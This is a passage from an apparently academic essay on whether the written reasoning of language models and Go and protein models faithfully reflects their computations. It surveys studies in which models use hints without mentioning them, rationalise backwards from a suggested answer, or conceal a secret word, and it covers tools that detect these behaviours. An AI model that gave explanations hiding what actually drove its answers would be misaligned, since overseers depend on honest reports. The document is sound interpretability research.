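LoGos and QUEEN write their reasons before they give their move, but this order doesn't guarantee that the move depends on those reasons. The text can influence the move, because each new word depends on the words before it, but the network can also use the position directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a choice between two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the text and a shortcut straight from the prompt.

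*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model taking the shortcut. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. When the researchers traced where the 0.8 came from, they found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4, although it wrote the 0.8 as a step leading to the answer.

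Models may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who call such text "performative". QUEEN's format makes this easy. It formally states its move at the end, but in a shortened example from Bhaskar and colleagues, the prose names the best move before describing the opponent's reply and the follow-up. The text after the move is named can hardly have led the model to choose it.

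Using the same model to make a choice and explain it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the same weights do both jobs. The shoppers misreported their reasons even though each used the same brain to choose and to explain. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as textbooks do. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from such texts but learned to do addition separately. This is a single example, and shared weights might still make a faithful explanation easier to learn, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li,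 Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues.

The third reply is more persuasive. A language model does only a limited number of steps in sequence for each word it writes, so on a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the process. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to succeed.

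How much this helps in Go depends on the move. Reading out a long fight may well require written steps. A quiet move may not, since KataGo's network already rates move 37 as a serious candidate before any search. LoGos seems to benefit from its text, while QUEEN needs its text less because it can draw on Leela's activations.

A model can also depend on the text it writes even if that text doesn't accurately explain its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal to treat a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, as stored intermediate work rather than a message to a reader. For example, a Go model might need the coordinates in its text to keep track of a sequence of moves, while the sentence about "solid influence" next to them has no effect on the move it chooses.

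### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers have mostly measured this on ordinary questions, by planting a cause and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that are long obsolete. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The largest drop in accuracy in the study was 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), and the written reasoning was misleading about how the models had reached their answers.

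In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They inserted a hint, such as a statement that the answer is C, and looked at cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives less than 20% for the same study, probably because the rate varied with the kind of hint and was often below 20% for a single kind. Anthropic had no obvious interest in making its own model look bad, which makes the study's findings somewhat more credible.

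When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have affected the answer, since a model can use a hint and an argument at once. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prompt that warns models against both leaving out factors that mattered and stating factors that did not. Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases in which a model makes a mistake in one step and later continues as if it had written the correct result. Following the written steps would lead to a different answer, so the model must have reached its answer in some other way.

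Researchers test whether the stated reasons matter by changing the text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four methods from work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023: making the model answer early, adding mistakes to its reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most of their tasks, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* correctly reports, but the 2026 paper says that larger models were generally more faithful.

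Some recent measurements of this kind are discouraging. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 short film reviews were positive or negative, and tested whether each written step was necessary for the answer. Only 14.1% of the steps were. The task partly explains such low figures, since a model that gets 95% right on film reviews hardly needs to reason about them. Removing one step may also change nothing because another makes the same point. But telling the model to explain why each step was necessary increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6 and raised the necessary share only to 15.4%. A different prompt raised that share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

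A correct answer doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that an answer should depend on, judging by their meaning, with the steps that actually affect its probability. The model tended to be uncertain about answers that depended on the wrong steps, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but those answers weren't consistently more or less likely to be right. If the same is true in Go, a model that finds KataGo's move nearly every time could still be giving reasons that played no part in its choice.

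None of these figures carries over directly to a Go model, which has to be tested on Go. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how its reasoning is structured.

### Editing the reason

For a model such as LoGos, which writes before it moves, the obvious test is to change the stated reason and see whether the move changes. An experimenter could take a position x in which three stones are in danger, and a second position x′ that differs by one stone, so that they are safe. The model writes its reasons for each, t and t′, and the experimenter cuts both texts off before they name or recommend a move. The next step is to combine each text with each board. If m is the rescuing move, then

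P(m | x, t) − P(m | x′, t′) = [P(m | x, t) − P(m | x, t′)] + [P(m | x, t′) − P(m | x′, t′)].

The first bracket measures the effect of the text by changing the text while keeping the board, and the second measures the shortcut by changing the board while keeping the text. Suppose the model plays m 90% of the time with the endangered stones and its own text, and 10% of the time with the safe stones and the text written for them. If it still plays m 80% of the time when given the endangered stones and the text saying they are safe, the text accounts for 10 of the 80 percentage points and the board for 70, so what the model wrote about rescuing the stones would have little effect on its move. If the figure is 20% instead, the text accounts for 70 points.

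The experimenter would need several controls:

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the stated reason, same board | The move changes | The reason may help decide the move |
| Reverse the stated reason, same board | The move stays | The reason does nothing, or the model noticed the edit |
| Paraphrase the reason, same board | The move changes | The model is sensitive to wording, so the other edits prove little |
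| Same board, but a different last move by the opponent | The move changes and the reason doesn't | The text leaves out a cause |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. A model that reads "these stones are safe" may detect from the board that they aren't and ignore the sentence, even if it would normally have relied on what it wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* has the same problem, since it also inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether they affect what follows. In Go, the experimenter can reduce the problem by editing claims that the model can't easily check, such as who wins a fight after eight more moves. Letting the model continue writing after the edit would also help, by showing whether it corrects the claim. If the text gives the same reason twice, the experimenter needs to edit both places.

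The last row relies on the fact that Go players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. After a game in which LoGos justified a poor reply by citing the stone at H8, Ma and colleagues suspected that it had a habit of playing near the opponent's last stone. An experimenter could test this by reordering the list of moves so that the opponent's last stone was somewhere else. If LoGos then played near that stone, the result would support the suspicion. LoGos would then have named the right cause in the H8 game, but in other games it may follow the same habit and write about territory instead.

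This test requires written reasoning that comes before the move. KataGo writes none, so there is nothing to edit, and checking whether an explanation of its moves is faithful requires comparing the explanation with what happens inside the network.

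## Training a model to report what a network computed

A researcher can change a network's activations and record how its output changes. Each experiment gives her a statement about that network, such as "Replacing what the network stores about the corner group changes its move from D4 to Q10." Whether the statement is true doesn't depend on how good it sounds as commentary. After thousands of these experiments, she has an answer key for training a language model to state the results of experiments that nobody has run. LoGos and QUEEN had no such key, so their training could reward good moves but not faithful reasons.

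### Interventions as an answer key

Li and colleagues tried this on language models. They call the network to be explained the target, and the model that writes the explanation the explainer. For a question q about the target M, an experiment T gives the answer E = T(M, q). Training adjusts the explainer to minimise

−log p(E | q),

averaged over many questions. This is ordinary imitation, except that the text to imitate reports the result of an experiment and not a commentator's opinion.

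In the patching task, the target is given "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace its activations at one word, in a block of neighbouring layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the sentence, the location and the copied vector, and must predict whether the target's answer changes and what it becomes. In the hint task, the target is given a multiple-choice question with an added line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer must predict what the target would answer without the hint. The answer changes in about half the cases in both tasks, so an explainer can't do well by always giving the same answer.

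In the feature task, the explainer describes what a feature from a sparse autoencoder encodes, such as "city names". The researchers insert the feature's direction where the explainer would normally receive a word. The answer key consists of labels that a language model wrote after reading texts that activate the feature, so it isn't based on interventions.

The table gives scores out of 100 on new cases. The target was Llama-3.1-8B in the first two rows and Qwen3-8B in the last two. Each model also served as the outside explainer for the other.

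| Question | Measure | Trained copy of the target | Trained outside model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature encode? | Similarity to the label | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What does this whole activation encode? | Correlation with real activations | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| What does patching change? | Exact answer | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What does removing the hint change? | Exact answer | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

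Whole activations are a harder test because the explainer had trained only on single features. The untrained copy did nearly as well on them, though the researchers gave it an advantage by counting the best of its five attempts.

Training needed surprisingly few examples, which matters because each one requires an experiment. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, or roughly 30,000 in all, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of the scores it got with over a hundred times as many.

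Even the best explainer got more than a third of the patching results wrong. Some of the labels used to score feature descriptions were also poor. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed about 27 to mistakes by the explainer and about 43 to bad labels. One feature was labeled "technical terms", but the explainer correctly described it as phrases that mark a contrast, such as "rather than". An explainer can apparently be more accurate than the labels it learns from, probably because errors in individual labels matter less when there are thousands of them.

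In each of these tasks, the explainer predicts the result of an experiment that the questioner has already chosen, rather than answering an open question such as "Why did the model answer France?" To get an explanation, someone would have to ask the explainer about many experiments and report the ones with large effects.

### Does a model have special access to itself?

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because a trained copy of the target model usually explained it better than another model did. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when explaining the features of a smaller model in the same family.

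Most of this advantage may come from the format of the vectors. After the researchers trained a conversion from the small model's activations to the large one's, the large model's score rose to 74.1 on features, and from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations. Llama-3-8B, an older version of the small model, explained the newer model's features as well as the newer model did. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while a copy of the target scored 43.5. So it helps if the explainer already represents things the way the target does, but it needn't be the same model.

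In the hint task, the explainer sees only the text and no vectors. An explainer that is a copy of the target could answer the question without the hint and report that answer. This would be a good way to predict the target, but it is closer to rerunning the decision than to observing it.

Earlier research asked whether models can predict their own outputs, and Binder and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* (2024) that they can learn to do so by introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or general tendencies, and that this alone could make each one better at predicting itself. A fair comparison would therefore use an outside explainer that is as similar to the target as possible. Llama-3-8B is such an explainer, and the advantage on features disappeared when it was used. Nisbett and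 Wilson's standard for people, that a self-report should beat an observer's guess, is hard to apply to models because the observer can be almost a copy of the target.

Without training, models rarely use whatever access they have to their own computations. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported in only 8.6% of cases that a hint had affected its answer, although the hint did so in about half.

### Answering questions about activations

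In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about the activations of another model, the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, or oracles, on about a million examples. They took the answers from the text that the target was reading. For instance, the target might be instructed to talk like a pirate, and the oracle would have to describe the target's tone from the activations alone. In other examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

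The researchers then tested the oracles on information that the text did not contain. In one test, the targets had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the targets had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle saw only activations from a sentence containing a person's name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open-weight targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong without expressing doubt, and that their answers don't show what mechanism produced the target's output.

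*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem called text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Similarly, an oracle for a Go network might reconstruct the board position and then write what a commentator would say about it, without using anything the network had computed about the position.

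### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for an answer key. They train two models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

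so a good description is one from which R can rebuild h. The researchers report the share of the variation in h that the rebuilt version accounts for, where 0 is no better than always giving the average activation and 1 is perfect. Both models begin by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to the activation, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

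To test whether changing a description would change the target model's output, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot. Before the model wrote its second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. With this steering applied, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

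The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training doesn't reduce them because the reconstructor can learn to ignore false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. General themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

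*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns a second limitation. A description can identify an activation without stating what the network does with it. For a Go engine, such a description might mostly give the stones' positions, because they account for much of what the activations contain, and leave out a small part of the activations that decided the move.

An explainer might help by describing the difference between a Go engine's activations after its chosen move and after its second-best one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this idea to language models, and recovered the secret word for most of the models that had learned to conceal one. But when the researchers built a vector by adding some concepts and subtracting others, the descriptions rarely mentioned the subtracted ones. That omission would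 matter in Go, because explaining why one move is better than another requires describing both moves.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a good check for text inversion. The researchers gave identical text to three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. The verbaliser gave three different answers, which it could not have got from the text.

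### What a language model is in a position to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which asks which of a model's representations it can put into words. Their method trains no explainer. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer, now and at later words, and average this over a thousand texts:

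J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives each word in the model's vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce.

When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears among these words, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

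Only a small part of an activation can be read this way. For a typical concept, it made up 6–7% of the variation in the concept's vector. Yet when the researchers swapped only this part for another concept's, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest of the vector.

A model can also use information without relying on the version it can report. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the reportable version. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers call such processing automatic and have no way to predict which tasks will rely on it.

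Choosing a quiet Go move may well be one of them. LoGos might be able to answer questions about influence in the centre while choosing its move from a representation that those answers don't depend on. Nobody has tested this, but LoGos is a language model, so the method should apply to it directly. The basic version can only name concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary, which "shoulder hit" probably isn't, so many Go terms would need an extended version. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a way to score longer expressions.

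### The reporter problem

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a general difficulty with training a model to report what another model represents. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a picture of it. The cameras would then show nothing wrong, but the AI's activations would still record the theft. The developers train a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those activations, and grade its answers on cases where people can tell what happened.

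Two different reporters do equally well in this training. One translates what the AI represents, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. Their reports differ only when people are fooled, which is when the developers most need the report.

In Go, professionals might grade the explanations of KataGo's moves. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 training positions, their assessment of which groups are alive matches the network's. A reporter that describes the network's assessment gets 950 answers marked correct, while one that predicts the professionals' assessment gets all 1,000. The grades therefore favour the second reporter, even though the goal is to report what the network computed.

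The table shows how far each method avoids this.

| Method | What training scores the words against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human or model judges | The judge's opinion | The explainer learns what the judge finds convincing |
| Activation Oracles | Facts about the text that the target read | The explainer answers from the reconstructed text |
| Natural language autoencoders | The activation itself | False claims cost little |
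| Interventions | Results of experiments on the target | The names come from people, and new kinds of experiment may fail |

Activation Oracles only partly avoid this problem. Training them requires questions with known answers, so it never covers cases where the network has worked out something people don't know. Their success with secret words suggests that they learn to do more than reconstruct the input text, but with a result of 21%, many of their answers could still be guesses based on what sounds likely.

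No human grades what natural language autoencoders write in their main stage of training. But they start from Claude's summaries, and a penalty keeps the later text from drifting too far, so some of what they write may only reflect what summaries usually contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses evidence that a verbaliser's explanations can come from its own processing rather than from that of the model it describes.

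Training on interventions is the best protection against an explainer that repeats what people believe, because such an explainer is marked wrong whenever the target behaves differently. In the hint task, a person might expect a sensible model to ignore a wrong hint. If the target follows the hint, an explainer that says it didn't is marked wrong. This protection covers only the kinds of experiment in the training data, and it works only if those data include enough cases where the target does something people wouldn't expect. It also doesn't cover the names given to vectors. An experiment can show that a certain vector changes the answer, but people or language models decide to call that vector "city names".

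The averaged-derivative method used by Gurnee and colleagues doesn't train a model to write reports, so there is no reporter that could learn to tell people what they want to hear. What it can express is limited in a different way, because it produces a list of words without stating how they are related.

### When the network has no words

KataGo and ESMFold can't explain their own computations because neither outputs text. A developer has to connect them to a language model, and Li and colleagues found that a model is worse at explaining another model's computations than its own, especially when it receives vectors in an unfamiliar format.

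Converting activations from one language model to another works fairly well. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated activations from several language models for a single verbaliser, without retraining it. A classifier then used the verbaliser's text to identify properties of the original model's state with 84.9% to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the verbaliser's own model. But language models all learn from text, so researchers can give two of them the same sentence and see which activations correspond. A language model has no comparable response to a Go board unless it has learned to read one.

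QUEEN's preparatory questions about pieces and attacks are one way to address this. Similar questions about liberties and captures for KataGo, or about distances for ESMFold, should teach the explainer to describe the board or the structure, but they wouldn't teach it what the network does with this information.

The method of Gurnee and colleagues doesn't work for Go or protein networks, because it requires a network that outputs words. One could calculate how an activation in KataGo affects the probability of each move, but the result would be a list of board coordinates, and someone would still have to find out what those moves have in common.

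LoGos and RumiFold would be easier to start with. Each is a single language model that both does its task and writes text, so a trained copy of it could serve as the explainer. But the results would be about these two models, not the stronger networks whose answers people most want explained.

### A proposal for KataGo

Nobody appears to have trained an explainer on interventions in a Go engine. The following is a proposal for how one might do it.

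The experimenter starts with the network's first impression, before any search. She takes a position where the network prefers move m to move m′, and makes a twin in which one White group has an extra liberty. She copies the activations at that group's points from the twin into the original and measures

effect = log [P(m) / P(m′)] before − log [P(m) / P(m′)] after.

Suppose the network gives R14 a probability of 60% and K10 a probability of 12%, and the patch changes these to 15% and 40%. The effect is about 2.6, and the preference reverses. The target sentence would be "The network prefers R14 to K10 because it treats the White group in the upper right as short of liberties; when that information is replaced, it prefers K10." If the preference hardly changes, the target sentence should state that the group's liberties don't matter to this choice.

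The phrase "short of liberties" needs its own test, because adding or removing a stone changes more than the liberties. The experimenter should make several near-copies of the position that add a liberty in different ways, and others that change something else about the group by a similar amount. She should use the phrase only if adding liberties changes the network's preference and the other changes don't.

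To answer an open question, such as "Why R14 rather than K10?", she would run the experiment for every group and every concept on her list, and write the answer from the largest effects. Sometimes, as may be true of Move 37, nothing on the list will have much effect. The correct answer is then that none of the tested concepts accounts for the preference, and training has to reward the explainer for saying so.

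KataGo's choice of move also depends on search, which allows a more direct experiment. The experimenter can overwrite the network's evaluation of one position in the search tree and run the search again. A model could then be trained to report the result in a sentence such as "KataGo would have played K10 if it had rated the position after White's cut three points better for White."

Test positions should come from games not used in training, since consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical. The experimenter should also exclude at least one whole concept from training, such as races between two groups to capture each other, to see whether the explainer can describe a concept it wasn't trained on.

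The most revealing test would use closed rings of stones, which KataGo often treats as safe when they are about to be captured. An explainer that has learned to report what the network computed should state that the network treats the ring as safe, while one that has learned to repeat what Go players say will get this wrong. Training can favour the first explainer over the second only if it includes cases where the network's evaluation differs from the textbook one. The training set should therefore include some known engine errors, with the rings held back for the test.

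Another check follows the example of the three models with different secret words. The experimenter could briefly train a copy of KataGo on rings until it evaluates them correctly, then show the original and the copy the same board. An explainer that only reconstructs the board will give the same explanation for both networks.

### The same recipe for ESMFold

For ESMFold, the correct answers for training can come from a test that the hairpin experiments did not run. In the early blocks, the experimenter erases the network's record of charge in the two arms of a predicted hairpin, then its record of oiliness, then of size, and checks each time whether ESMFold still predicts the hairpin. Erasing random directions of equal strength serves as a control. A target sentence would be: "ESMFold's hairpin at residues 20–34 remains when its record of charge there is erased, but becomes a helix when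 its record of oiliness is erased."

Making 30,000 examples this way requires at least 60,000 runs of ESMFold, one normal and one with an erasure for each example. This takes a lot of computation but no laboratory work. As in the hairpin experiments, some outputs will have broken chains or overlapping atoms, and the experimenter should discard these.

The test set should contain protein families that are entirely missing from training, because related proteins often share both a fold and the sequence patterns behind it. It should also include motifs other than hairpins, such as sheets formed by distant parts of the chain, where ESMFold may work differently.

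Myoglobin's predicted shape hardly changes when two of its helices are removed, and this shortened version could serve the same purpose as the rings. An explainer that recites biochemistry would say that the helices pack together to shield their oily residues from water. If erasing oiliness doesn't change the shortened version's predicted shape, that explanation won't match the answer key.

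## How faithful an explanation must be to count as a reason

An explainer trained on interventions might one day write, "KataGo played R14 because it treats the White group in the upper right as short of liberties." Even if every test supports this sentence, a philosopher could object that it gives only a cause and that a reason is something more, and an engineer could object that it leaves out nearly everything the network computed. Answering them requires deciding what a reason is and how much an explanation may leave out.

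### Three uses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is what the agent took to count in favour of the action and acted on. An explanatory reason explains the action, whether or not the agent thought about that reason.

The normative, motivating and explanatory reasons for an action can differ. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But if members of the government introduce it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, they are acting on a different reason. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason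 is his belief in it.

The invented engine that played on the left because it treated White's corner as dead is much like Othello. The corner can live, so its death can't count in favour of the move. If an engine can have motivating reasons, the corner's supposed death is one. The explanatory reason is the fact that the value network treats the corner as dead. There is also a normative reason for the move, which is that White will lose a turn in the centre, but the engine didn't respond to that reason.

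A good reason to predict a protein's fold can differ from what causes the fold. In the invented hairpin, the four opening residues don't help hold the structure together. But if such residues usually open hairpins, they are good evidence that this stretch forms one, and a biologist who knew the statistics could sensibly rely on them. Citing the residues would then justify the prediction without explaining why the protein forms a hairpin.

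### Having a reason and acting on it

The best-known argument that an agent's reasons must be causes comes from a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. A man who flips a switch wants to turn on the light, and believes that flipping the switch will do it. (Davidson calls any explanation of this sort a "rationalization", which is almost the opposite of a post-hoc rationalisation.)

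A person can have the attitude and the belief, perform the action, and still have done it for another reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain but also wanting him out of the way. Both desires fit the act equally well. If only one of them moved the poisoner, Davidson says that desire was his reason because it caused the act. He presents this partly as a challenge to anyone who disagrees to give another account of what "because" means in "He did it because he wanted Charles out of the way."

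Go commentary has the same gap. A commentator who lists three things a move achieves has given three normative reasons for it. All three can be correct without showing which of them, if any, led the engine to the move.

One objection, inspired by Wittgenstein, is that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, not by naming a cause. If a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, we understand the movement once we learn that he was signalling. Davidson agrees that reasons fit actions into patterns, but an explanation can fit the pattern and still be false. The driver could be approaching the turn and know that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend.

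Another objection is that causes operate through laws, and no law connects wanting light with flipping switches. Davidson replies that a law must exist but needn't use the concepts in the explanation. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events reported on those pages. Likewise, "The engine played R14 because it treated the group as weak" can be true even though the exact regularities concern millions of multiplications rather than groups.

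Critics also argued that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence but have to discover causes. Davidson answers that people can be wrong about their reasons. The poisoner, for example, may be wrong about which desire moved him. Nisbett and Wilson's study is better evidence for this than an imaginary case, because real shoppers wrongly denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

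The hardest problem is that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. A Go player who wants to win and believes that R14 wins might get so excited that her hand shakes and she drops the stone there. Her desire and belief caused the stone to land on R14, but she didn't play it for that reason. Davidson admits that his conditions don't fully define acting for a reason. Experiments on networks face a similar difficulty. Erasing ESMFold's record of charge might remove a hairpin from its prediction only because the change puts the network into a state it never otherwise reaches, not because charge affected the pairing.

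According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again. The unsolved problem suggests that an agent's reason must cause the action, but that causing the action isn't enough to make something the agent's reason. The first requirement is already very useful for judging explanations, because it rules out any stated reason that made no difference to the action.

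### Can a folding model have reasons?

Davidson's conditions concern agents with beliefs and desires, and it isn't obvious that ESMFold has either.

The best argument that a folding model can have reasons compares them to reasons for belief, since the model predicts rather than acts. A juror who convicts because of a fingerprint has a mental state about the fingerprint that both leads to and supports another about guilt. ESMFold has a similar structure. Its early blocks record the charges on two arms of the chain, its later blocks record how close the arms are, and steering the recorded charges changes whether the model pairs the arms. Opposite charges are evidence of pairing, so the early records also support the later ones. Like beliefs, the records can be wrong. Davidson also requires a favourable attitude, such as a desire, but he counts even a passing fancy as one.

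The best case against saying that a folding model has reasons begins with a thermometer. The height of its mercury carries information about the temperature, can be wrong, and causes the reading, yet nobody thinks the thermometer has a reason for its reading. A juror who relies on a fingerprint does have a reason, because she takes it to support guilt and would stop relying on it if she learned that the police had planted it. ESMFold can't consider whether charge is good evidence for a fold, and the aim of predicting accurately belonged to the people who trained it. Davidson also holds that we can attribute beliefs only to something whose states fit together in a broadly rational way, and folding models do badly by that standard. AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same fold after researchers replace 40% of the residues with unsuitable ones. If a biochemist said she had predicted a fold because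 of its oily core, but kept her prediction after someone destroyed the core, we would doubt that the core had been her reason.

The case against models having reasons seems strongest for folding models. It is less clear for Go engines, because KataGo's search compares moves by their expected results and abandons a move when it finds a refutation. It is even less clear for LoGos, because it writes down considerations that might influence its move.

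The choice of tests doesn't depend much on whether ESMFold has reasons or only causes. Someone who thinks it has reasons still needs evidence that a particular one caused the prediction. If it has only causes, we can still make the more modest claim that the prediction depended on a feature that the model represented and that counts in favour of the prediction. "The model's reason" can be shorthand for this modest claim.

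### Faithfulness by degrees

Faithfulness can also be partial. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that researchers usually treat it as all or nothing, and use a counterexample to show that a method is unfaithful. Since a counterexample nearly always exists, finding one teaches us little. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

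They also want the measurement to exclude people's opinions of the explanation, which measure plausibility, and the correct answer to the task, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Both exclusions are sensible. But their claim that nobody can obtain training data for faithfulness is too strong, since Li and colleagues later obtained some from interventions.

One way to measure faithfulness is to ask people to predict the model. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a person sees an input and an explanation but not the model, and has to say what the model will do. The test is harder, and more informative, if the reader has to predict the model on altered inputs that the explanation doesn't mention. If A(E) is the share of altered inputs that readers get right with explanation E, and A(0) is the share they get right without it, the explanation contributes

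A(E) − A(0).

The subtraction matters because a reader who knows only that KataGo is very strong can already predict many of its moves.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation helps in choosing the alterations. As Fleisher (2022) summarises it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, X causes Y if changing X, without changing anything else that leads to Y, changes Y in a variety of circumstances. A causal explanation therefore implies what would have happened if things had been different, and the test checks whether that implication is correct. On a Go board, the test again needs several alterations that each change the liberty but otherwise differ.

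Suppose an analyst says of a hypothetical Go engine, "It defends a threatened group if the group has three liberties or fewer, and otherwise plays elsewhere." She tests this explanation by asking readers to predict whether the engine will defend in each of 1,000 altered positions. The threatened group is ordinary in 960 of them, and in the other 40 it forms a closed ring and is short of liberties. Some readers get no explanation, some get the rule about liberties, and some get that rule plus the sentence "It treats closed rings as safe, however few liberties they have."

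| What readers had | Ordinary groups | Closed rings | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 816 of 960 (85%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 82.2% |
| The liberty rule | 912 of 960 (95%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 91.8% |
| The rule and the sentence on rings | 912 of 960 (95%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 94.6% |

The liberty rule adds 9.6 percentage points overall and nothing at all on rings. The overall figure hides this because rings are rare. If w is the share of rings, then

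A = (1 − w) · A(ordinary) + w · A(rings).

With w = 0.04, the sentence on rings adds less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. But an opponent who knows the weakness might steer half of the games into such positions, raising w to 0.5. The liberty rule then predicts the engine 55% of the time, and the longer explanation 90% of the time. How faithful an explanation is therefore depends on which inputs one cares about, and anyone who reports a single figure should say how they chose those inputs.

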